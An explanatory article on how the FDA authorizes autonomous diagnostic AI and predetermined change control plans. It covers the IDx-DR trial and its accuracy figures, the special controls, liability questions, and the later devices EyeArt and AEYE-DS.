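# FDA authorization of autonomous diagnostic AI and predetermined change control plans

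## How the FDA authorizes medical software

Autonomous diagnostic AI is software whose diagnostic results people act on without a clinician first interpreting the same data. To sell such software in the United States, a manufacturer needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2018 the FDA authorized the first such system, IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The agency also accepts predetermined change control plans (change plans, or PCCPs), in which a manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make to its device and the tests each change must pass. Once the FDA has authorized the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Congress added change plans to device law in December 2022. The two practices make medical software an early test of whether a regulator can let an AI system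 develop by approving a limited range of changes in advance.

The FDA authorizes autonomous diagnostic AI and predetermined change control plans under a system of device regulation that dates from 1976, when nearly all medical devices were physical objects. Some of its rules work well for software, but its rule on changes works poorly for software that is retrained, which is why change plans exist.

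### When software is a device

US law defines a medical device mainly by its purpose. Software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, even if it runs on an ordinary computer. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act narrowed this definition by excluding software for hospital administration, healthy lifestyles, patient records, and the storage or display of data. It also excluded some "clinical decision support", which is software that helps a clinician decide what to do. The FDA explains how it currently interprets that last exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document. Guidance documents set out the agency's interpretation of the law but are not binding.

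Decision-support software escapes device regulation only if it meets four conditions, which two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, went through in a webinar for industry:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring instrument.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
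- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

Under the condition on images, software that diagnoses disease from an image is a device whether or not a doctor checks the result. This covers most diagnostic AI. Faruq and Deoras give a pair of examples. In the first, a program uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, which the radiologist then revises and finalizes. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against that program if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. In the second, the same program also analyzes the image to produce the findings, which makes it a device under active oversight.

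### Three classes and three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by how much control they need. Class I devices need only general controls, which are the baseline duties of device makers, such as registering with the agency and labeling products truthfully. Class II devices also need special controls, which are requirements for a particular type of device, such as a specified performance study or a warning in the labeling. Under the FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), a device belongs in class III if there is too little information to show that these controls would make it acceptably safe and effective, and it sustains life, is of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or presents a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

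Most devices that need review reach the market through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the device law. The manufacturer compares its product with a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and must show that the two are "substantially equivalent", though not necessarily identical. According to the FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices*, the comparison includes intended use, design, performance, safety, effectiveness and labeling. The claim fails if no predicate exists, if the new device has a new intended use, or if its technology differs in a way that raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. A manufacturer also cannot take the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another. The advantage of this route is that a company can rely more on the predicate's safety record and less on new clinical evidence, according to *FDA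 Issues Guidance on 'Substantial Equivalence' Process* (Gaffney, 2014).

A new type of device falls into class III automatically, however low its risk, because the FDA has not yet classified it. De Novo authorization lets low- and moderate-risk devices with no predicate move to a lower class. NIH's *De Novo Pre Submission Meetings* (2023) describes the review as a standalone determination of whether general controls, or general and special controls together, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The probable benefits must also outweigh the probable risks.

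When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new class of device, publishes the special controls that apply to it, and allows later manufacturers to use the device as a predicate, according to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*. A competitor with a similar product can then file a 510(k), so the first company strongly influences what evidence later companies must provide. The FDA also publishes a summary of the evidence behind each grant, and these summaries are a main public source on how the agency judged a new kind of AI. If the FDA declines a request, the device stays in class III and the company may not sell it.

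Class III devices typically need premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route. The manufacturer must show with its own evidence, normally including clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective, and showing that it is equivalent to another product is not enough.

The FDA "clears" a 510(k), "grants" a De Novo request and "approves" a PMA. "Authorize" covers all three. A company that calls its cleared product "FDA approved" is claiming a stricter review than the product went through.

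### Intended use, and the ordinary rule on changes

The FDA authorizes a device for a specific intended use, which covers what the device does, which patients it is for, and who uses it. Suppose a manufacturer has clearance for a program that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays for radiologists, and now wants to sell it to clinics that have no radiologist, where it would issue reports by itself. The manufacturer needs a new submission even though the code is unchanged, because the old evidence came from radiologists working with the program and is of little use for judging how often the program is wrong on its own. If no device with the new intended use is on the market, the new submission cannot be a 510(k).

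Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a manufacturer must file a new 510(k) before it makes a major change to a device's intended use or a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The regulation covers devices cleared through 510(k) and most devices authorized through De Novo. PMA devices have their own rules on changes, which are at least as strict.

The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains that the significant effect in the second trigger can be positive or negative. A manufacturer that changes its software to improve clinical outcomes significantly will therefore probably have to file. Because the regulation covers what a change *could* do, a manufacturer whose risk assessment concludes that a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness must submit a new 510(k) even if all the routine testing goes well.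 The manufacturer may not sell the changed device until the FDA has cleared it.

Many software changes do not require a new submission to the FDA. These usually include patches made only for security and repairs that return a device to the specification the FDA cleared. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a laboratory system cuts off a specimen number when it meets an invalid character, which could attach results to the wrong patient. Because the cleared specification already covered invalid characters, the manufacturer can fix the fault and document the change without filing. But a company that adds a new calculated measure to a brain-activity monitor must file, because an error in the calculation could lead a physician to a wrong diagnosis.

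When a manufacturer changes a device, it must compare the new version with the one most recently cleared, not just with the previous release. This stops a company from making a large change through a series of small, unreviewed ones. Each new clearance sets a new baseline, so the comparison does not go back to the first version sold.

A machine-learning model's behavior depends on numerical parameters, often millions, that a training procedure sets from example data. Retraining repeats that procedure, usually with more or newer data. This changes parameters throughout the model, so its answers may change even on images unrelated to the reason for retraining. The closest match to retraining in the 2017 guidance is a complete rewrite of a "core algorithm", which the FDA says may be significant enough to require a new 510(k) even if the performance claims stay the same.

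Manufacturers retrain models mainly to make them more accurate, but a significant gain in accuracy triggers a new submission, so retraining that achieves very little is the most likely to go ahead without one. Leaving a model unchanged also carries risk, because its accuracy can fall as scanners, patient populations and clinical habits change and the incoming data move away from the data it was trained on. Engineers call this problem data drift.

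The ordinary rule still has a benefit, because someone outside the company reviews each significant new version before it is used on patients. For a product that changes every few years, the burden seems modest. But a company that could usefully retrain its model every month would always have a submission pending, and some versions would be out of date before the FDA had cleared them. Under a change plan, the agency instead examines the planned changes and their tests once, at the start. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance on these plans.

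### Autonomy and adaptivity

Autonomy in medical AI concerns who acts on the result, while adaptivity concerns whether the algorithm changes. People often confuse the two when they say loosely that a system "acts by itself".

Assistive AI produces output that a clinician weighs before making the diagnosis, such as a box drawn around a possible tumor. With autonomous diagnostic AI, no qualified person reads the image before the result takes effect. The FDA's glossary of digital health terms gives the example of a product that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports without a radiologist. The glossary places the two on a spectrum, which is sensible because a clinician in a crowded clinic may add very little, so software labeled as assistive can come close to autonomous. Faruq and Deoras describe automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions. A busy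 doctor may follow wrong advice, or may miss something because no alert appeared.

A manufacturer has to prove different things for assistive and autonomous products. For an assistive product, the natural question is whether clinicians do better with the software than without it. An autonomous product has to be accurate by itself, because no later reader will catch its mistakes. The FDA now treats autonomy as a separate dimension of risk. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an agency discussion paper that considers the degree of autonomy alongside the harm a wrong output could do.

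Adaptivity describes how a model changes after release. A locked algorithm always gives the same output for the same input until the manufacturer releases a new version. In continuous learning, which the FDA calls "continual machine learning," software changes the model automatically as new data arrive, without human review of each change. Manufacturers commonly take an approach between these two, in which engineers retrain the model at the company, test it, and ship it as an update. The model is locked between updates but changes a good deal over five years.

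Autonomous and assistive programs can each be either locked or adaptive. IDx-DR was autonomous and locked. An assistive, adaptive program might adjust itself every night to the corrections of a hospital's radiologists, who would still read every scan.

Autonomy and retraining also fall under different parts of the regulation. Moving from assistive to autonomous use changes the software's intended use, even if the code stays the same. Retraining normally leaves the intended use unchanged but raises the question of safety and effectiveness. Permission to change the model therefore doesn't allow a manufacturer to remove the doctor.

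### How to read the accuracy of a diagnostic test

The measures used to show that a device is accurate, or that a new version is no worse than the old one, all require a reference standard, which is the best available determination of who has the disease. For an eye photograph, this might be the judgment of a panel of expert readers. Any mistakes the panel makes will also make the device's scores less accurate.

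Suppose 1,000 people take a test, and the reference standard shows that 100 of them have the disease.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the person | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Test clears the person | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. If it flags 90 of 100, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, so if it clears 810 of 900, its specificity is also 90%. Most models produce a score, and the manufacturer picks the cut-off above which a score counts as positive. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but also causes more false alarms. A company can therefore raise sensitivity without improving the model, which is why either figure means little without the other.

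Predictive values measure what patients tend to ask about, which is how likely they are to be ill given their result. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 90 of 180, or 50%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not have it, here 810 of 820, or about 99%. Both depend on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 people had it, the same test would flag 9 of them along with 99 healthy people, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 8%. So even if a device's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, most of its positive results can be false when a clinic uses it on a healthier population.

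A study also tests only a sample of patients, so its results depend partly on chance. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. For a sensitivity of 90 out of 100, a standard method (Wilson's) gives a range of roughly 83% to 94%. For 9 out of 10, the sensitivity is still 90%, but the range is about 60% to 98%. If a regulator wanted confidence that the true sensitivity was above 80%, the larger study would pass and the smaller one would fail. The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many participants have the disease, so a trial of a thousand volunteers can still leave sensitivity uncertain if few of them are ill.

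## IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic system

In January 2018 IDx, which the University of Iowa (2018) described as a company built on the university's research, asked the FDA for permission to sell software that detects diabetic retinopathy in a family doctor's office. No similar device was on the market, so IDx used the De Novo pathway. The FDA had designated the software a Breakthrough Device, which brings closer guidance and a faster review. The FDA granted the request on April 11.

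Diabetic retinopathy is damage that high blood sugar does to the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Small blood vessels bulge, leak and bleed, and in advanced disease fragile new ones grow. Some patients also develop diabetic macular edema, in which fluid collects in the macula, the central part of the retina that gives sharp vision. Treatment works best early, often before the patient notices symptoms, so doctors recommend regular eye exams even for people with diabetes who see well.

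Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that fewer than half of US patients keep to the recommended exam schedule, with no improvement in 15 years despite large campaigns. More than 24,000 people in the US lose vision to the disease each year. The exam usually requires a separate appointment with a specialist, and some areas have few specialists. Clinics have tried photographing the retina and sending the pictures to a remote reader, with mixed success according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, an article on the use of IDx's software in clinics. IDx-DR returns its result while the patient is still in the clinic, and no specialist has to read the pictures.

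### From photograph to result

A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye with one particular camera, the Topcon NW400. One is centered on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the macula. A program on the clinic's computer sends the four images over the internet to a server that analyzes them.

An image-quality algorithm on the server first checks the images' focus, color balance and exposure, and whether they show the right part of the retina. If there is a problem, the operator gets feedback and retakes the images. In the trial, after three failed attempts, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and made up to three more. If the images are still inadequate, the software gives no disease result. Under the labeling, the clinic should then retest the patient or refer them to an eye care provider.

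Usable images go to the diagnostic algorithm, where separate detectors look for the typical signs of retinopathy: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), hemorrhages, and exudates (fatty deposits left by leaking vessels). Most of the detectors are convolutional neural networks, a kind of machine-learning model suited to images, and IDx trained them on more than a million small patches of retinal photographs. Another machine-learning model combines their outputs into a single disease level. Abràmoff and his co-authors argue that this design lowers the risk of racial bias, because hemorrhages and exudates are signs of the disease in patients of every ethnic group.

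The doctor receives one of two results within seconds. A positive result means more than mild retinopathy and includes an instruction to refer the patient to an eye care professional. A negative result includes an instruction to rescreen in 12 months. These instructions follow existing recommendations from the American Academy of Ophthalmology, which called for yearly exams for people with no retinopathy or mild retinopathy, and an evaluation for treatment for people with more severe retinopathy or macular edema.

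### The pivotal trial

A pivotal trial is the main study on which a manufacturer bases its application. IDx paid for this one, and the company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, and his coauthors designed it with advice from the FDA on the endpoints and the statistics. Between January and July 2017, they enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites.

The operators were ordinary clinic staff, who had to attest that they had never photographed an eye before. Each had four hours of training before the study and none afterwards. The FDA needed to know how the whole autonomous system performs when its eventual users operate it, because a photographer's mistakes can cause a wrong result as easily as an algorithm's.

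The reference standard came from the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has graded retinopathy for many major clinical trials. After the clinic's operator finished, a certified photographer dilated the patient's pupils and took stereo photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina as IDx-DR analyzes. The photographer also took an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which shows the retina in cross-section and reveals swelling that a photograph can miss. Three experienced readers graded the photographs on a standard severity scale without knowing the software's result, and the center used the majority grade.

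Because IDx stood to gain from a good result, an outside firm locked the software before the study and held its outputs, which IDx could not access until the data were final.

Of the 900 people enrolled, 892 completed all the procedures, and 852 of those received a grade from the reading center. IDx-DR gave a disease result for 819 of the 852 (96.1%) and rated the images inadequate for the other 33. About a quarter of patients needed eye drops to get images the software could use.

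Nearly half of the people without usable data had clouded lenses or lenses that the graders could not assess, compared with a tenth of the others. Black participants made up 47% of the people without usable data and 28% of those with it, although the paper reports no significant difference by race. Some of the gap comes from missing reading-center grades, which the software did not cause.

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page, gives most of the same results as the paper. The table combines results from both.

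| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Value the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Performance threshold | 85% | 82.5% |
| Simple count | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% (556 of 621) |
| Main estimate in the paper | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |
| Counting edema seen only on OCT as disease | 85.9% | 90.7% |
| Worst case for missing grades | 80.7% | 89.8% |

The FDA's announcement, available as Drug Discovery and Development's *FDA Permits Marketing of AI-based Device to Detect Certain Diabetes-related Eye Problems* (2018), uses the simple counts. The paper's main estimates come from a statistical model, and the two measures differ for separate reasons.

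The researchers adjusted specificity to account for how they recruited patients. Partway through the trial, they began to seek out patients with very high blood sugar so as to find enough people with retinopathy to measure sensitivity. This practice, called enrichment, left the sample sicker than an ordinary clinic's patients, and the software raised more false alarms among these recruits. The researchers used a model to estimate that specificity would have been 90.7% without enrichment.

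For sensitivity the protocol had no such correction. The model used the Firth adjustment, a standard way to reduce bias in small samples. With no other variables in the model, this amounts to adding half a person to each outcome, and 173.5 out of 199 is 87.2%. (The FDA's summary labels 87.2% as corrected for enrichment, which doesn't match the paper's account of its own method.)

To succeed, the trial had to show with 97.5% confidence that IDx-DR's sensitivity was above 75% and its specificity above 77.5%, and it did. The paper also reports that the system exceeded thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The whole confidence interval for specificity is above 82.5%, but the interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, so only the estimate is above 85%. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that IDx-DR catches more than three-quarters of cases, and weaker evidence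 that it catches more than 85%.

For the worst-case figures, Abràmoff and his co-authors assumed that the software was wrong about all 40 people who had no reading-center grade. Even then, the results ruled out the lower values.

The software missed 25 of the 198 people with disease, but it flagged everyone with a severity grade above the lowest that counts as more than mild. It also flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, but only 16 of the 19 whose OCT scans showed swelling at the center of the macula. The expert readers had seen that swelling in the photographs of only six of the 19, so a trial that used photographs alone as its reference standard would have overlooked most of these cases.

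An almost identical version of the software had earlier reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory image set. The paper gives several reasons for the drop of about ten percentage points: the reference standard in the clinics drew on more information than the software had, newly trained staff took poorer pictures, and the patients were less selected. Manufacturers often test new versions of an algorithm on stored images because it is cheap and quick. The IDx-DR results suggest that these tests can overstate how well the software will perform in a clinic.

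Abràmoff and his co-authors cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. The comparison with IDx-DR is only rough, because those studies had different patients and no doctor in the pivotal trial made a competing diagnosis. The trial also did not follow patients afterwards. AAFP's *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, an appraisal for family doctors, states that nobody knew whether better detection led to earlier treatment or less vision loss.

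### What a result means for a patient

In the trial, IDx-DR flagged 238 people, of whom 173 had the disease, a positive predictive value of 72.7%. It cleared 581 people, of whom 556 did not have it, a negative predictive value of 95.7%. But about 24% of the people in this analysis had the disease, partly because of the enrichment. Among the 500 people recruited without enrichment, 19% had it.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 10% have more than mild retinopathy. At the trial's sensitivity, IDx-DR flags 87 of the 100 who have it and misses 13. At the trial's specificity, it clears 806 of the 900 who don't and wrongly flags 94.

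| | Flagged, has disease | Flagged, no disease | Cleared, has disease | Cleared, no disease | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial (819 people, 24% with disease) | 173 | 65 | 25 | 556 | 73% | 96% |
| Example (1,000 people, 10% with disease) | 87 | 94 | 13 | 806 | 48% | 98% |

The general formula for the positive predictive value is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

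In the example, this gives 0.0874 ÷ (0.0874 + 0.0945), or 48%. More than half of the people the clinic refers would not need the referral. About 98% of negative results would be correct.

Prevalence is also likely to fall as a clinic keeps using the software. IDx-DR is only for people without a diagnosis of retinopathy, so the clinic stops screening patients with it once a specialist diagnoses them. If prevalence is lower among the remaining patients, the positive predictive value will fall too.

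In its decision summary, the FDA judged that false positives and false negatives were both tolerable. A false positive leads to an exam by an eye specialist, which patients with diabetes should have every year anyway. A false negative can delay treatment, but retinopathy usually progresses slowly and the patient will be screened again. The argument about false positives is convincing, but the one about false negatives is less so, because it relies on patients coming back, and the case for the device was that so many of them skip their exams.

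Rescreening also helps less than it seems to. In a small repeatability study, 24 people each went through the imaging ten times, with different operators and cameras, and the software gave the same answer every time for 23 of them. A patient whom IDx-DR misses today would therefore probably get the same result tomorrow. A later screening catches the disease mainly because it has become worse by then. Relying on rescreening is acceptable for a slow disease, but it would not be for a fast-growing cancer.

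### The De Novo order and its special controls

The order, DEN180001, placed IDx-DR in class II and created a new device type, "retinal diagnostic software device", under 21 CFR 886.1100. It authorized health care providers to use IDx-DR with images from the Topcon NW400 camera to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who had not been diagnosed with retinopathy. The authorization did not cover using the software with other cameras.

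The FDA's announcement lists patients who should not have the test, including people with lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, people who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye, and people with certain known retinal diseases. Pregnant women should not have it either, because retinopathy can advance very quickly in pregnancy. The trial had also excluded most of these groups, so the FDA had no evidence on how the software performs for them.

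IDx-DR checks for only one disease, so it can miss others that an eye doctor might notice. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software gave six of them negative results because it detected no retinopathy. The labeling therefore states that the device does not screen for glaucoma, and the FDA advised patients to have complete eye exams at 40 and at 60 even if their results are negative.

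eCFR's *Title 21*, the online text of the regulation, sets out six special controls. They apply to every later device of this type as well as to IDx-DR:

1. **Software documentation.** The manufacturer must analyze the hazards and test the software against them. Its documents must describe the algorithm fully, specify what the camera has to deliver, and cover cybersecurity and component failures that could lead to an incorrect report.
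2. **Clinical data.** A study under realistic conditions must measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with confidence intervals. It must also measure how much results vary between users and cameras. The manufacturer cannot count several images of one patient as independent evidence without a good reason.
3. **Training.** The manufacturer must provide a program that teaches users to take and process good images.
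4. **Human factors testing.** The manufacturer must test whether the training works. IDx's goal was for newly trained operators to get four usable images from at least 80% of patients.
5. **A protocol for changes.** The manufacturer must have a written way to identify changes large enough to matter for safety or effectiveness.
6. **Labeling.** The label must explain how to obtain good images, report the clinical results and describe the patients in the study. It must warn that the device gives only a screening diagnosis, does not treat the disease, and is not for detecting anything beyond its authorized use. It must also stress that patients need follow-up care.

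None of these controls sets a minimum accuracy. The values of 85% and 82.5% were used in IDx's trial but do not appear in the regulation. A later manufacturer must measure its device's accuracy and show that the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, so the FDA decides case by case how much less accurate the new device can be.

### The protocol for changes

The fifth control is the part of the order closest to a change plan. It requires a protocol that describes "the level of change in device technical specifications" that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The ordinary rule on changes, which already applies to the device, uses the same test. The control adds a duty to work out in advance how much change in the device's own specifications would meet that test.

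IDx submitted such a protocol with its request. According to the decision summary, the company intended to keep improving the algorithm, and the protocol addressed the risk that an improvement would change the number of false positives or false negatives. If a change reached the specified level, IDx would have to file a new 510(k). The summary doesn't give that level, so outsiders cannot tell how much IDx could change the algorithm without a new filing.

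The IDx protocol identifies which changes are significant enough for the company to send to the FDA, whereas a change plan lists changes the company can make without sending them. Under both, the manufacturer has to say before the product goes on sale which properties of its algorithm matter and how it will measure changes in them, and the FDA has a chance to disagree.

### An "adaptive algorithm" that was locked

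IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized in 2018, does not keep learning from patients. The regulation's wording could easily suggest otherwise, because it defines a retinal diagnostic software device as one that "incorporates an adaptive algorithm" to evaluate images of the eye.

The version in the trial was locked, with a preset cut-off, and an outside firm made sure it stayed locked. The product on the market was locked too. Medical Xpress (2019) named IDx-DR as an example of a locked device in a report on the FDA's plans for software that learns. Gottlieb (2019), the agency's commissioner, wrote in April 2019 that the AI devices authorized so far were generally locked and that manufacturers updated them at intervals, checking each new version by hand. Hogan Lovells (2019), the law firm that represented IDx before the FDA, went further and wrote that the agency had cleared or approved only locked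 algorithms.

Neither the regulation nor the decision summary explains the word "adaptive". The FDA most plausibly meant an algorithm whose parameters come from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The word is still in the regulation, but it does not permit manufacturers to sell software that changes by itself.

### What the software decides and what people decide

The FDA authorized IDx-DR to judge on its own whether a patient's photographs show more than mild retinopathy. The software also judges whether the photographs are good enough for that. People remain responsible for the rest. IDx-DR is a prescription device, so a clinic can obtain it only through a physician or on a physician's order. Staff have to check that the patient is eligible and take the photographs. The doctor passes on the result and arranges the referral. An eye specialist then examines the patient,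 makes the full diagnosis and decides on treatment.

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 article, describes the system as a screen that identifies patients for referral and does not make final diagnoses. This is accurate for positive results, since a specialist will look at the eye and can correct a false alarm. The software is more autonomous when the result is negative. The labeling tells physicians to review the results, but a family doctor who cannot read a retinal photograph has little basis for doubting a negative one. Unless the patient develops symptoms or sees an eye doctor for another reason, nobody looks at the eye again for a year. In the trial, 71% of the people with a result were negative, and in the example above it would be 82%.

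### Who is liable for a wrong result

None of the special controls deals with liability, so who pays for a harmful mistake depends on contracts, insurance and the courts.

IDx now trades as Digital Diagnostics and sells the system as LumineticsCore. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* (Abràmoff, Mortensen and Tava, 2021) states that the company "assumes liability for the performance of the AI" because the system is fully autonomous, and adds that this helps physicians to accept it. Abràmoff was the company's executive chairman and Tava a shareholder, so the statement is a commercial promise as well as an ethical argument. The promise has some financial backing, as *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education*, a 2019 article, notes that the system carries malpractice and liability insurance.

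The promise does not cover misuse by the clinic. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, a 2023 review, summarizes Abràmoff's view that the creator of an autonomous system should be liable for harm when the clinic uses it properly and within its label, and that the clinic is responsible for such use. If staff went outside the label by screening a pregnant woman and the software missed her retinopathy, the clinic would be at fault. With assistive AI, the clinician would remain liable because they can evaluate the output independently.

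The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organization, adopted a similar policy in 2019 and reaffirmed it in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution that a member submitted to an AMA section, contains the text. The AMA holds that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for system failure or misdiagnosis and "must accept this liability", through insurance and in their agreements with users. It also holds that if another party, such as an insurer, forces doctors to use a system and so keeps them from avoiding harm, that party should be liable.

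The American Medical Association (AMA) is a professional association and cannot bind software companies, so Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava overstate its policy when they describe it as requiring developers to accept liability. The policy sets out the positions the AMA will argue for. The AMA's support for autonomous systems is also limited. Another of its policies calls for a qualified human in the loop of medical decisions, with few exceptions. The AMA went further at its 2026 annual meeting. *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* describes new policies under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously.

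Even a developer that accepts liability can limit it. In *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (2023), Saenz, Harned and colleagues, including Abràmoff, explain that a developer may negotiate a cap on what it owes a hospital, or require the hospital to cover harm caused by hospital staff. A developer could be liable for negligence if it failed to validate its system properly, for instance by testing it on its training data. It could also breach its contract if the system did not meet the specifications that the FDA had cleared.

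Neither ground clearly covers the most ordinary kind of harm, a missed diagnosis when the software works as the FDA authorized it to. Based on the trial, IDx-DR misses about 13 of every 100 people with the disease. One of those people may lose their sight even though the developer validated the software carefully and it met its specifications. Whether "liability for the performance of the AI" covers that patient depends on the contract's wording and on how a court would define a failure.

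Doctors' liability is also uncertain. Saenz and her co-authors expect judges and juries to favor a physician who followed a well-validated autonomous system, and they expect a physician who ignores a correct recommendation and harms a patient to face more risk. But they rely partly on experiments with simulated jurors, and they acknowledge that only real lawsuits will settle the matter. Stanford HAI (2024) analyzed 51 cases of physical injury involving AI or other software, called the case law sparse, and found that traditional product liability rules fit software badly. For now, who pays for a missed case of retinopathy depends largely on an agreement between the developer and the clinic, to which the patient is not a party.

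## Autonomous systems after IDx-DR and how they were changed

Once the FDA had created a class for IDx-DR, other companies could enter it with a 510(k), and three have done so. Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device*, a page named after the FDA's product code for these systems, lists eight authorizations between April 2018 and July 2026. Four were for new products: IDx-DR, EyeArt, AEYE-DS and iPredict-DR. The other four were for changed versions of the first three. Each time, the company asked the FDA for permission before releasing the change, the procedure a change plan is meant to replace.

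### EyeArt, the first follower

Eyenuk, a company in Los Angeles, began its trial of EyeArt when no autonomous system was on the market, and designed it to support a De Novo request. The FDA authorized IDx-DR first, so Eyenuk filed a 510(k) with IDx-DR as the predicate. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the filing as K200667. The agency received it on March 13, 2020 and cleared it on August 3, 143 days later.

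Like IDx-DR, EyeArt sends two photographs of each eye to a remote server, but it reports on each eye separately. It also reports whether each eye has vision-threatening retinopathy, meaning severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular edema.

Innolitics' *K200667* page reproduces the 510(k) summary. The applicant writes a 510(k) summary and the FDA publishes it, but the FDA writes the decision summary for a De Novo request. The analysis covers 655 of the 942 people who consented to the trial, at seven primary care sites and four eye clinics. To match the group that would use the product, Eyenuk left out 122 people from specialist retina clinics, 96 with a recorded history of retinopathy, and others who were too young, were ineligible or did not finish. Two graders at a reading center scored wide-field photographs of each eye without seeing EyeArt's result, and a more experienced grader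 settled significant differences.

A later FDA summary (2023) pools the results. EyeArt flagged 168 of the 178 eyes with more than mild retinopathy (94.4% sensitivity) and gave a negative result for 922 of the 1,068 eyes without it (86.3% specificity). For vision-threatening disease, sensitivity and specificity were both 92.7%. Healio's *FDA clears EyeArt AI system for diabetic retinopathy screening* (2020) repeats the figures from Eyenuk's press release, 96% sensitivity and 88% specificity, which are slightly higher than the pooled results.

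These scores are calculated per eye, while IDx-DR's are calculated per person, so the much higher sensitivity here can't be compared directly with IDx-DR's 87.4%. A healthy person avoids a false alarm only if the software clears both eyes. If mistakes in the two eyes were independent, a specificity of 86.3% per eye would be about 74% per person (0.863 × 0.863). Mistakes in one person's eyes tend to occur together, so the real figure is probably between 74% and 86%. Sensitivity is probably higher per person than per eye, because the software has two chances to detect disease in someone who has it in both eyes.

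EyeArt's reference standard also came from photographs alone, so it could have missed macular swelling of the kind that only OCT scans revealed in the IDx-DR trial. If it did, EyeArt's sensitivity would be overstated.

The trial's evidence is weakest for the setting that matters most, a family doctor's office with ordinary patients. Only 45 people came from primary care while sites were enrolling patients in the order they arrived. EyeArt flagged all 11 of their diseased eyes, but because the sample was so small, the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 74% to 100%. Another 335 people joined at primary care sites after Eyenuk allowed sites to seek out patients at higher risk. In that group, EyeArt flagged 92 of 99 diseased eyes and cleared 457 of 534 healthy ones.

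Eyenuk compared EyeArt with IDx-DR on type of technology, input photographs, results, software architecture and cameras. The algorithms were different, but Eyenuk argued that this raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness because the trial supported EyeArt's performance. It made the same argument for EyeArt's per-eye results and its extra result on vision-threatening disease. The comparison did not include accuracy. So in this class, "substantially equivalent" means that the software does the same job from the same kind of images and has an acceptable trial of its own. Because the special controls require clinical data from every manufacturer, a later device can rely less on its predicate than is usual in the 510(k) route.

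### AEYE-DS and the handheld camera

AEYE Health applied for FDA clearance of its system, AEYE-DS, in April 2022. The FDA database lists the clearance on November 10, 199 days later, under number K221183. The pivotal study had 531 participants. According to Innolitics' *K221183* page, the company had to show a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%, and the results were 93.0% and 91.4% with two photographs per eye. Both thresholds differ from those in IDx's trial, since the regulation sets no minimum.

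AEYE-DS can also work from a single photograph of each eye, centered on the macula. This saves the operator time and made it easier for the company to move to a handheld camera. In April 2024 the FDA cleared AEYE-DS for use with one, the Optomed Aurora. Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening* reports the company's claim that this was the first such clearance for a fully autonomous system. A portable camera can be used in places where nobody would install a tabletop one, but it is harder to hold steady and keep in focus.

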